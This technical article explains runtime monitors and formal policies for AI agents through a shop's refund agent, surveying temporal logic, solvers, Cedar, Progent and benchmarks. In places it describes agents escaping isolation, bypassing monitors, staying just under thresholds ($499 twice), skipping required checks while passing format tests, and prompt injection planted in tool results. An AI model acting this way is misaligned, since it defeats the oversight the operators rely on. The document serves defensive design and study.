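The $480 refund after a free replacement meets all three premises, and the shop still loses the money because the policy doesn't match the intent. *Tether* (2026) partly addresses this by proving that a detailed policy upholds a few shorter statements, whatever the agent does and however long the trace. The policy in its experiments has 24 rules plus long lists of exceptions, which is a lot to check by eye. A short statement such as "Secret data never reaches the agent" is easier to agree on. A language model tries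 to write the proof and Lean rejects it if it is faulty, but somebody still has to choose the right statement to prove.

### Does the guarantee hold for very capable agents?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how isolation failed during OpenAI's internal evaluations in July 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some critics argue that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it, but the paper argues that such failures don't make containment inherently ineffective. It calls for implementations that apply the principles of containment across the entire boundary, though it acknowledges that these are difficult to build, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

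That reply seems right about the logic but seems to understate the practical risk a little. The theorem holds for an agent of any ability, but its premises are claims about real software, and a more capable agent is better at finding an overlooked tool or a bug in the monitor. The paper itself treats the model as a potential attacker of the monitor. So the proof doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but the model's behaviour still affects how confident anyone should be that the premises will continue to hold.

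This favours small systems. The refund agent has five tools, so two engineers could probably list every route to the bank account in an afternoon. An agent that can write code may be able to bypass the monitor, so Kaptein and colleagues, who are otherwise enthusiastic about runtime enforcement, call complete interception an architectural assumption.

### Safety and liveness

There are rules that no monitor can enforce, even when every premise holds. The theory starts from a distinction that Alpern and Schneider (1985) made precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a rule as the set P of all traces that obey it.

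A *safety property* rules out some "bad thing". If a trace σ breaks the rule, there is a definite point i after which no continuation β can repair it:

`if σ ∉ P, then for some i and every β:  σ[..i]β ∉ P`

A *liveness property* requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Whatever the agent has done so far (α), there is still some way to continue that satisfies the rule:

`for every finite α there is a β with  αβ ∈ P`

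The shop's first rule is a safety property because once $620 has gone out without approval, a manager's later signature doesn't undo the violation. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow, so nobody can prove from a finite log that it broke this rule.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. For example, "The agent holds the refund until a manager decides" forbids paying before the decision (safety) and requires that the manager eventually decide (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property.

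Schneider later showed that the split matters for enforcement, because a monitor that can do nothing but watch a run and halt it enforces only safety properties. At each step, the monitor has only the trace so far. Suppose that trace breaks the rule but a later action could repair it. If the monitor lets the run continue, the run might stop before the repair and leave the rule broken. If the monitor halts the run, it may cut off one that would have satisfied the rule. Safety properties are the rules whose violations can never be repaired, so the monitor avoids this problem only for them.

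The shop's monitor refused step 5 but let the agent carry on to step 6, instead of stopping it altogether. Schneider considered monitors that notify the program of a violation rather than stop it, and found that allowing this doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules. *Kairos* (2026) similarly concludes that a monitor for AI agents that can only release or refuse each action can enforce only safety properties, because it has to decide at once.

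The monitor can therefore block improper refunds but can't make the agent issue legitimate ones, so an agent that does nothing still complies fully with the policy.

Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. "Every valid claim gets its refund within 14 days" is violated at a definite moment, midnight on the last day, and blocking the agent's actions doesn't stop the clock. The monitor can at most alert a clerk on day 13. Schneider used a deadline of this kind to show that some safety properties are unenforceable too, so the converse of his theorem is false.

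Under the theory, an agent checked by several monitors obeys all their rules, so the shop can write and test its three rules separately. Adding a restriction never breaks a safety rule that already holds, though it may block legitimate work.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can suppress an action and insert it later. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not change runs that already obey the rule.

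Suppose the shop requires a matching entry in its accounts for every refund, and the agent may make the payment and the entry in either order. If it pays first, the trace breaks the rule until the entry appears. A monitor that can only halt runs would have to stop the agent at the payment. An editing monitor holds the payment, lets the agent continue as if it had gone through, and releases both actions once the agent makes the entry. If the agent never makes the entry, no money leaves the account. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

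Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique can enforce renewal properties, apart from a few degenerate cases. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps reaching points where the run so far satisfies the property. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

The policy "every claim that the agent opens is eventually settled" doesn't qualify when claims can overlap. There may never be a moment when no claim is open, even if the agent eventually settles each one, so a monitor that waited for such a moment would hold back everything forever. If only one claim could be open at a time, the log would satisfy the policy after each settlement and the technique would work.

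The method also fails for actions that need a response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor can't hold a message until it sees the reply, because no reply will come until the message is sent. The refund agent has the same problem at step 3, because the manager can't answer a request that the monitor is holding. A payment is easier to delay, as long as the agent doesn't need the bank's confirmation straight away. *Kairos* applies delayed release to AI agents and adds that the monitor must notify the agent if it refuses a held action. Otherwise the refund agent might write to a customer about a payment that was never sent.

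### Leaks that no single run reveals

Rule 3, that customer records never leave the company, is harder to enforce than it looks, because the agent can reveal what a record contains without sending it. Suppose the agent books express collection for customers whose records contain earlier complaints, and ordinary collection for everyone else. Its emails to the courier include no records, but a courier who has noticed the pattern can tell from the type of booking whether a customer has complained before.

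A single trace can't reveal this leak, because an express booking could have many reasons. To find it, someone would have to compare two runs whose inputs differ only in the customer's record and check whether the courier receives something different.

Clarkson and Schneider named requirements of this kind in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce, whereas an ordinary property is a condition on each run separately. One strict version requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. A language model that words its emails differently each time would fail even if it leaked nothing, but other versions allow for randomness.

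Like secrecy, "the average response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

Restricting what a system may do can make it reveal more. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An outsider who sees a 1 can't be sure of the secret, because the system could have output 1 whatever the secret was. If the system is no longer allowed to output a fixed 0 or 1, it always reveals the secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts it in favour of explicit policies that they can be tightened predictably. That holds for forbidding actions, but not for secrecy in general.

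In practice, monitors prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter safety rule. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file, so the monitor only has to track whether a read has occurred. This rule would stop the refund agent from leaking data but would also make it useless, because the agent reads the customer's record at step 2 and so could never send the confirmation at step 6. More selective rules need a record of which data influenced which action. A later section explains how to keep one.

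*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys languages researchers have since developed for writing such requirements and algorithms for checking them, including during operation. But it is hard to see how the shop would use them at the moment of a refund, because it has only the current run and no second customer who differs only in the record for comparison.

How much this matters depends on the kind of leak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds an information-flow failure in all eleven real attacks it analyses, but it counts plain theft, such as sending a password to an attacker's server, as one of these failures. A rule about single traces can often catch that kind of theft.

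### Why not prove that the model itself is safe?

An agent would not need a runtime monitor if an analysis had already proved that it can't break the policy. Schneider made this point about programs, and compilers can produce such proofs for certain policies and programming languages.

The main obstacle to verifying an agent's behaviour is that nobody has a usable description of which runs a language model can produce. A proof would have to cover every message that a customer might write and the model's response to each one. Kaptein and colleagues argue that verification is impossible for agents because the same agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, which leaves no single behaviour to verify. That can't be the whole explanation, because verification tools routinely handle programs with many possible runs.

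Without such a description, engineers can safely assume only that the model might propose anything, including a $10,000 refund to a stranger. A proof about the model fails under that assumption, but the monitor's theorem still holds because it already covers every sequence that the agent could propose. The engineers then have to verify a program that makes a few comparisons, which is far easier than verifying a language model.

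In exchange, the guarantee covers less. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not cover made-up facts, flattery or deception within the model. The refund agent could obey all three rules and still tell the customer at step 6 that the money will arrive tomorrow, even though the bank needs a week.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

All of this assumes that a policy answers yes or no. Kaptein and colleagues propose a graded alternative, which they call policies on paths. Each policy is a function

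`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

where A is the agent's identity, P is the trace so far, s* is the proposed action and Σ is information shared among all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function is deterministic, so an auditor can still reproduce every score.

Ordinary access control is a special case of a policy that returns only 0 or 1 and ignores the trace. Instructions in the agent's prompt don't count as policies, because they change what the agent is likely to propose but can't block an action. The shared information is useful when, for example, a shop runs 100 agents and two of them refund the same order. Neither agent's trace shows anything wrong, but a common record of refunds does.

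One of the paper's examples scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. Suppose the shop rates customer records at 6 on a scale of 10. Every outgoing mail after step 2 then scores 0.6. The shop could let actions below 0.3 pass, pause those up to 0.8 for a person to check, and block the rest.

To combine several policies, the paper uses

`v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)`

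A second policy that returns 0.3 for the same mail would raise the combined score to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. The paper treats this as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is correct only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return only 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40, and the paper acknowledges that a large set of policies could block actions that no single policy would block.

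The organisation then sets a risk budget B and tries to get as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations below B. This makes the trade-off between violations and output explicit, since an engine that blocks every task avoids all violations but produces nothing.

A graded policy also gives a weaker guarantee. A yes-or-no policy guarantees that no forbidden action takes effect, while a graded one guarantees only an acceptable average, and only if the scores are true probabilities, which nobody has shown. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The software it describes comes from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, and uses the scores as severity ratings because the data to calibrate them don't exist yet. The 0.6 in the shop's example comes from someone's opinion about customer records, not from a count of leaks. However,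 six of the paper's eight example policies return only 0 or 1.

An agent might also learn to keep each step just under the threshold. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan around their policies in this way, an assumption they call fragile. Strict rules have a similar weakness. The shop's rule blocks an unapproved $501 refund, but an agent that knows the limit can still refund $499 twice.

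## How do rules that look at one action at a time work?

The simplest policies judge each action by itself. A rule of this kind tests the name of the tool, the arguments of the call and the identity of the caller. The monitor then allows the action, blocks it or sends a person an approval prompt. The shop's rule 2, that refunds go only to the original payment card, could look like this:

```
allow pay_refund
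when  caller = refund_agent
and   card = original_card(order)
```

The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. At step 4 of the trace, the agent proposes `pay_refund(order = 4417, amount = 620, card = 0031)`. The monitor confirms that the caller is the refund agent and finds in the shop's database that order 4417 was paid with a card ending in 0031. The call meets both conditions of rule 2, but rule 1 still requires the manager's approval.

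Now suppose the customer writes that the old card has expired and asks for the money on a card ending in 7756. The agent proposes the same call with the new number. The new number doesn't match the old one, so no rule allows the call, and the monitor returns an error that the agent can explain to the customer.

The original card number has to come from the database, because if the agent supplied both numbers, it could enter 7756 twice and pass the check. The shop could also remove the card argument, so that the tool always pays the original card and the card doesn't need to be checked.

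The rule also grants permission instead of forbidding something, which matters when a fact is missing. If the agent mistypes the order number, the lookup finds no card. A rule that forbids refunds to a different card may then have nothing to compare and let the call through, but the rule above doesn't match, so the monitor blocks the call. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns written policies into rules of this kind. For anything that needs approval, the program prefers the form that blocks when a fact is missing.

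### Inside the agent's software or at a gateway

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, put the check inside the software that runs the agent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their examples covers money transfers:

```
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the user has to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. The condition `is_to_family_member` is a Python function that someone has to write correctly. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or make a language model reconsider the plan. AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a framework for building agents, and can intervene before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes.

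Amazon puts the check at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. A Cedar rule names the caller, the tool and the gateway, and can add conditions such as the refund limit in AWS's example. Forbid rules override permissions, so AWS suggests one as an emergency stop:

`forbid(principal, action, resource);`

This rule has no conditions, so it blocks every call. If the shop adds the name of the refund tool as a condition, the rule blocks only refunds.

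Both kinds of check are fast. AgentSpec took under 3 milliseconds on average to evaluate its conditions, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds. For Cedar, AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* claims that developers typically see less than 1 millisecond. That is the vendor's figure, and it doesn't measure how many harmful actions a policy stops. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), several of whom work at AWS, provide stronger evidence about the language itself in *Cedar*. They modelled the language in Lean and proved important properties of its design.

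AgentSpec's tests measure harmful actions. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories where the agent's code did not contain the fault. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

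The rules did better in a simulated household, where the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions. Without the rules, it had carried out up to 79% of them in the worst category. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules kept the vehicle within the law in every run.

These results show that the language can express useful rules, but not how well the rules handle unanticipated dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they then tested. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as "moderate", their rating for clearly described studies that use curated benchmarks and lack independent replication.

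### Policies as constraints

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any values can satisfy all of a given set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Given `amount > 400` and `amount < 500`, it might return 450. It would report that no amount satisfies both `amount < 400` and `amount > 500`.

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) used a solver to check an airline's customer-service agent. The airline comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates conversations with customers, and has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy document. The researchers translated the policy into constraints with the help of a language model and manual review. A later section covers this kind of translation.

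When the agent proposes an action, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the call's arguments. The solver then checks whether those facts, the policy and the statement "this call is permitted" can all be true together. If they can, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the checker blocks the call and returns the conflicting conditions to the agent, which gets up to three attempts to find another way.

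This test gives every call the benefit of the doubt, so the direction of a rule matters a great deal. Suppose the shop writes rule 2 as

`card = original_card → may_refund`

and the agent proposes a refund to card 7756 when the original card is 0031. The solver finds no contradiction, because the rule only covers the case where the cards match. The refund goes out. The shop should have written

`may_refund → card = original_card`

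Now a refund is permitted only if the cards match. These don't match, so the solver finds a contradiction and the checker blocks the call. Winston and colleagues found the first kind of mistake in an automatic translation of the airline's policy. The translation allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but never prohibited later ones.

In tests, about half of the agent's changes to the airline's database were invalid without the checker, compared with 29% with it. With the checker, the agent also made fewer of the correct changes. Its overall task success was similar, but more consistent when it repeated a task.

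The study compared changes with those the benchmark expected, so some of the remaining 29% may have obeyed the policy but been wrong for the task. The language model that extracts the facts could also have caused some errors. If it records that a customer booked yesterday when the booking was last week, the solver applies the policy correctly to the wrong date.

The shop doesn't need a solver to check one refund, because the monitor has every value and can compare them directly. A solver is more useful before deployment, when nobody knows which calls the agent will make.

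### What the shop can analyse before deployment

Suppose the shop wants to correct its refund limit from `amount < 500` to `amount ≤ 500`. Someone can ask the solver for a call that satisfies

`new_policy(call) ∧ ¬old_policy(call)`

which means a call that the new policy allows and the old one didn't. The solver returns a refund of exactly $500, as the shop intended. If someone had typed 5000 by mistake, it might return a refund of $3,000. If the shop lowered the limit to 300, the solver would find no such call, which proves that the change allows nothing new. Ordinary tests can only try some of the possible amounts.

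The proof is reliable only if the translation of the policy into logic is accurate. According to the talk abstract *Cedar*, the language's designers chose its features so that this translation is sound and complete, meaning the logical formula captures exactly what the policy allows. AgentSpec's Python conditions are harder to analyse because Python functions can do almost anything.

The same method finds contradictions between rules. If one rule allows refunds only on open orders and another only on closed orders, each looks reasonable by itself, but the solver would show that together they block every refund. AWS customers can validate a policy when they create it and choose to have it rejected if validation finds any problem.

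Some faults can be found without a solver. Yu and colleagues checked rules that a language model had extracted from τ²-bench's airline and shop policies, using little more than the list of tools and their arguments. They found faults in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop, including duplicates from repeated extractions.

| Fault | Airline | Shop | What it would look like for the refund agent |
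|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | "No action before a manager approves" also blocks the request for approval |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading | 5 | 0 | The agent needs permission to look up an order |
| The rule tests an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | The card check applies to the mail tool |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Refunds require a fraud check, but no tool performs one |
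| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 | A rule meant for refunds applies to everything |

A stronger model still produced some of these faults. One of its airline rules required customers to log in before any action, but the airline had no login tool, so the rule would have blocked every call.

The checks examine one rule at a time, so they miss some problems that arise when rules are combined. For example, two rules both pass the checks even if each blocks the tool that the other needs.

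A rule can also run without errors and still be wrong. For a telephone company, the language model was given an instruction to make sure that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. It produced a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found this mistake by replaying the rules on recorded conversations. In runs that the unprotected agent had completed successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The shop could test its rules in the same way by replaying last year's refunds.

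### Permissions for each task

Fixed rules have to allow everything the agent might legitimately need, so the refund agent can read any customer's order, even though the claim about the espresso machine concerns only one. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) try to restrict an agent to what its current task requires.

In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. Forbidding rules override allowing ones, and Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows. In the espresso machine example, the first policy might allow refunds only on order 4417. Once the agent has read the order, the model can add the condition that the card number must end in 0031.

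These updates create a new risk, because the model writes them after reading tool results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such instructions could loosen the policy. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver to compare each update with the current policy:

`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

Here A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy. If P′ allows only calls that P already allows, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person or a setting chosen in advance must approve it. Only 6% of updates in the tests needed approval.

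Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the bank records, messages and web pages that an agent reads. With Progent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In both tests, the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion, to represent a careless user. The results are more impressive because they didn't depend on careful review, but the solver's comparison stopped nothing, so the reduction in attacks came from the policies that the language model wrote. On AgentDojo, the first policy without any updates reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

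Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller, openly available model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it from 79.2% to 62.5%. With Yu and colleagues' own fixed rules, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 70.8%. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and with only 16 tasks, the difference in completion could be due to chance.

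The explanation of Progent's failures is more persuasive than the percentages. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded, 12 came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy based on that request can't distinguish the right account from the attacker's. A fixed rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before stops the attack, but in one of the two tasks it also blocked the legitimate payment, because the account number appeared only on the bill.

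Another problem for the shop is that Progent assumes the person making the request is honest, but the refund agent takes requests from customers, some of whom may be thieves. If a model wrote the agent's permissions from a thief's message, the thief would help decide what the agent could do. Progent also supports fixed rules whose prohibitions no task policy can override, and the shop would want its own three rules to be among them.

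### What one call can't show

A rule that tests only the current call can't take earlier actions into account. Suppose the agent refunds $300 for a broken kettle and an hour later proposes the same refund again. The customer isn't owed the second payment, but the two calls are identical, so the rule treats them the same way. The next section covers rules that check the whole trace.

A database can sometimes supply the missing information. If the payment system marks the kettle's order as refunded, the monitor can look up that mark just as it looks up the original card. But this only works for facts that some system records, and the shop's database has no entry showing that `damage_claim.pdf` contains a customer's home address.

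Tools that run arbitrary code are a more serious problem. Listing a folder and deleting it are both calls to the command line, so a rule that tests only the tool's name has to allow both or block both. AgentSpec's rules for code therefore check the program's text for things such as destructive commands (like `rm`, which deletes files) or web addresses outside an approved list.

A program can delete a file without using `rm`, or it can assemble the command from pieces of text while it runs. Wang and colleagues describe their text check for web addresses as an initial safeguard and acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program could make the check more accurate. Even then, no checker can correctly decide for every possible program whether running it will delete a file. The shop can avoid the problem by not giving the refund agent a command line.

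### Many prohibitions need only simple rules

Attacks that look very different can break the same rule. AgentDojo's banking tasks include nine attacker goals, and Yu and colleagues covered the payments to the attacker with three rules. For seven of the nine goals, the rule only has to check whether the user named the receiving account, however the attacker's instructions are worded. In 8 of 288 attack runs, however, the agent sent money to an account the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

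Simple rules also helped in ordinary customer service, where nobody was attacking the agent. When Yu and colleagues tested their rules on τ²-bench's airline tasks, the share of the agent's database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Under a more lenient reading of the requirement that customers confirm changes, the starting figure is 36.8%. In the benchmark's shop tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

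*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a similar check on the same airline. The check compared each proposed change with the current database and refused 33 calls, including 14 cancellations that the airline's rules didn't allow and 8 compensation payments of the wrong amount. Task success rose by 15 percentage points, with a plausible range of 4 to 26, and the share of runs with a wrongful change fell by 19 points.

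A learned checker can judge things that these rules can't express, but it is slower. Yu and colleagues built a version that reads the full conversation before every change, and it made the simulations take 74% longer, while their own rules took microseconds.

A rule set can also be small enough for people to read. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers τ²-bench's shop, airline and telephone company with 45 rules for 43 tools. Its developers reviewed and corrected every rule by hand, but the rules cover only the parts of each written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

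## How are rules about an agent's whole history checked?

The monitor can't check the shop's first rule from the refund call alone, because the manager's approval came earlier in the trace. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules like this one. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to specify how programs should behave over time.

### Temporal logic and the shop's first rule

The statement "a manager has approved a refund on order 4417" is false at steps 1 and 2 of the refund agent's trace and true from step 3 onwards. Temporal logic handles such changes with operators that refer to other steps. `ALWAYS p` means p holds at every step, and `ONCE p` means p holds now or held at some earlier step. Logicians usually write these operators as □ and ◆.

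With them, "every refund above $500 has an earlier approval for the same order" becomes

```
ALWAYS  for every order o and amount m:
        refund(o, m) and m > 500  →  ONCE approved(o)
```

The arrow means "if … then". An if-then statement counts as true when its first half is false, so any step without a large refund obeys the rule automatically. The original trace passes:

| Step | What happens | Refund above $500? | `ONCE approved(4417)` | Obeys the rule? |
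|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads order 4417 | No | False | Yes |
| 2 | Agent reads the customer's record | No | False | Yes |
| 3 | Manager approves a refund on order 4417 | No | True | Yes |
| 4 | Agent refunds $620 on order 4417 | Yes | True | Yes |

Steps 5 and 6 are mails, so they obey this rule too. If the agent pays before it asks, the trace fails:

| Step | What happens | Refund above $500? | `ONCE approved(4417)` | Obeys the rule? |
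|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads order 4417 | No | False | Yes |
| 2 | Agent reads the customer's record | No | False | Yes |
| 3 | Agent refunds $620 on order 4417 | Yes | False | No |
| 4 | Manager approves a refund on order 4417 | No | True | Yes |

The trace still violates the rule despite the late approval, because `ALWAYS` also applies to step 3. This table shows what an auditor would find in a finished log. A monitor checks the refund before it is issued, so it would block step 3.

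The variable o also requires both halves of the rule to refer to the same order. If the manager approved order 4471 by mistake, a refund on order 4417 would still break the rule.

For this rule, the monitor only has to keep a list of approved orders, so it doesn't need to reread the whole trace before each action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a general version of this idea. Its monitor simplifies each rule after every action and keeps only the part that still has to be checked, so the work per action doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

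Writing the rule formally also exposes some gaps in it. `ONCE approved(4417)` stays true forever, so one approval would cover repeated $620 refunds on the same order. The shop can use another temporal logic operator, `SINCE`, to require that the agent has made no refund on the order since the approval. The approval also doesn't specify an amount, so a manager who agreed to a $620 refund would also have authorised one for $6,200. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* recommends tying each approval to the exact recipient and amount.

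The shop must also decide what makes `approved(o)` true. At step 3 the agent calls a tool that asks the manager, who might say no. If the monitor counted the call itself as approval, the agent could satisfy the rule by asking and then ignoring the answer.

### Time limits, running totals and follow-up actions

An approval from last year probably shouldn't authorise a refund today. Some temporal logics allow a time limit on an operator, so that `ONCE[0,24h] approved(o)` is true only if `o` was approved within the last 24 hours.

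*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tried such rules in MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against temporal formulas. One rule allowed an agent to export data only if somebody had consented within the last 24 hours. The researchers wrote a short log with consent at hours 0 and 50 and exports at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly flagged only the export at hour 48. The three exports were identical apart from their timing, so a rule that checks only the call itself could not have distinguished them.

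MonPoly can also count events within a time window, for example to flag the third command to the same device within six hours. Xiao and colleagues' monitor keeps running counts and totals, which would help with the agent that stays under the $500 limit by refunding $499 twice. The shop could require approval as soon as the total refunded on an order passes $500. A refund that the monitor blocks doesn't enter the history, so it wouldn't count towards the total. These totals cover only one session, so to catch an agent that makes the second refund in a new session, the shop would have to store the total somewhere permanent, such as the order database.

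Rules can also refer to the future, as in the liveness property "after every refund, the agent eventually mails the customer". Xiao and colleagues keep such a rule pending, remind the agent of it at the end of the session, and record a violation if the mail still doesn't go out. If a stricter rule requires the agent's next action after a refund to be the mail, the monitor can reject any other action at that point.

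### Enforcing the order of actions

Xiao and colleagues tested temporal rules on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow an organisation's operating procedures. They used 280 tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit the requested action in some tasks and forbid it in others.

| How the agent was supervised | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
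|---|---|---|
| No procedure at all | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging every call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal rules | 90% | 98% |

The second model stopped as many forbidden tasks as the temporal rules did, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a smaller model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the temporal rules still stopped 98%. This is good evidence that how well the checks work doesn't depend much on the quality of the agent.

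This was a favourable test, though, because SOPBench supplies each procedure as an exact tree of conditions, which the researchers could convert into rules without interpreting any prose. Most companies instead have a prose policy document written by several people over several years. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for the monitor.

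*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the rules earlier, while the model is still writing the tool call. Its system, Agent-C, has a rule language built around words such as "before" and "after". One rule for an online shop lets the agent read an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email. The lookup must have succeeded, and the customer it found must own the order. Agent-C queries the shop's database for facts like these because they may not appear in the trace.

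A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it calculates how likely every possible continuation is, and one is then selected at random or by rank. When the beginning of a tool call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back, makes the offending continuation less likely and lets the model try again. For example, a model that starts writing a call to read an order may instead write one that looks up the customer first. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so with models such as GPT-5, Agent-C waits for the complete call and asks for another if that call breaks a rule.

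Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the airline and online shop tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They measured conformance (how often the agent followed the rules) and the *safe success rate* (the share of tasks it completed correctly without breaking the policy).

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Safe success rate without | Safe success rate with |
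|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% conformance score mostly shows that the software works as designed, because Agent-C refuses every call that breaks its formal rules. It doesn't show that those rules captured everything in the written policy. The improvement in safe success is smaller but more informative, because a system can reach full conformance by refusing every call. Even with Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 25% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 29%.

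The tests also leave out harder kinds of agent, such as those with a web browser or a command line, which don't have a short list of tools or a database that Agent-C can query to check facts. The airline and the shop each have both.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work. Many agents now load "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from outside suppliers. The skills' documentation contains rules that nothing enforces. In one recorded run, an agent processing video from a car estimated how the camera had moved, then used the estimate to mark moving objects such as pedestrians. The rules required the estimate to be checked before any other skill used it, but the agent skipped this check. The final output still passed a format test, so the run looked successful.

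The rule that the agent broke has the same shape as the shop's first rule:

```
ALWAYS  for every result x:
        needs_check(x) and used(x)  →  ONCE checked(x)
```

VIGIL turns the trace into a list of facts and the rule into constraints, then queries an SMT solver once for each decision. If the solver finds a contradiction, VIGIL blocks the action and reports the conflicting facts, which identify the step at fault.

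On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver applies the rules exactly, so the errors must come from the recorded facts, the translation of the documentation into rules, or the labels. VIGIL also found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs of published skills. One came from a defect in Nvidia's skills, which Nvidia has acknowledged.

Li and colleagues assume that their recorder captures everything the agent does. If a skill runs a script, VIGIL records the call that starts the script but not what happens inside it. The detection rates also don't show whether an agent can still finish its task after VIGIL blocks a step.

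### Tracking what influenced an action

To check its third rule, that customer records never leave the company, the shop needs to know which actions a record may have influenced. Knowing the order of actions isn't enough, because the agent reads the record at step 2 and every later action follows that read, including the harmless confirmation at step 6. A log of such influences is called *provenance*.

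*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor called FORGE that stores provenance as a graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow leads from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. For example, an arrow leads from a tool call to its result. When the model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from everything in the model's context, because nobody can tell which parts the model used.

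The graph is more useful than a list when several agents work at once. If one agent reads a secret file and a second agent sends an email a moment later, a list shows only that the read came first, while the graph also shows whether any information passed between the agents.

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right, and the symbol `:-` means "if". With slightly simplified names, the main example in the paper is:

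```
Untrusted(e) :- OutsideInput(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).

Secret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).

Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
```

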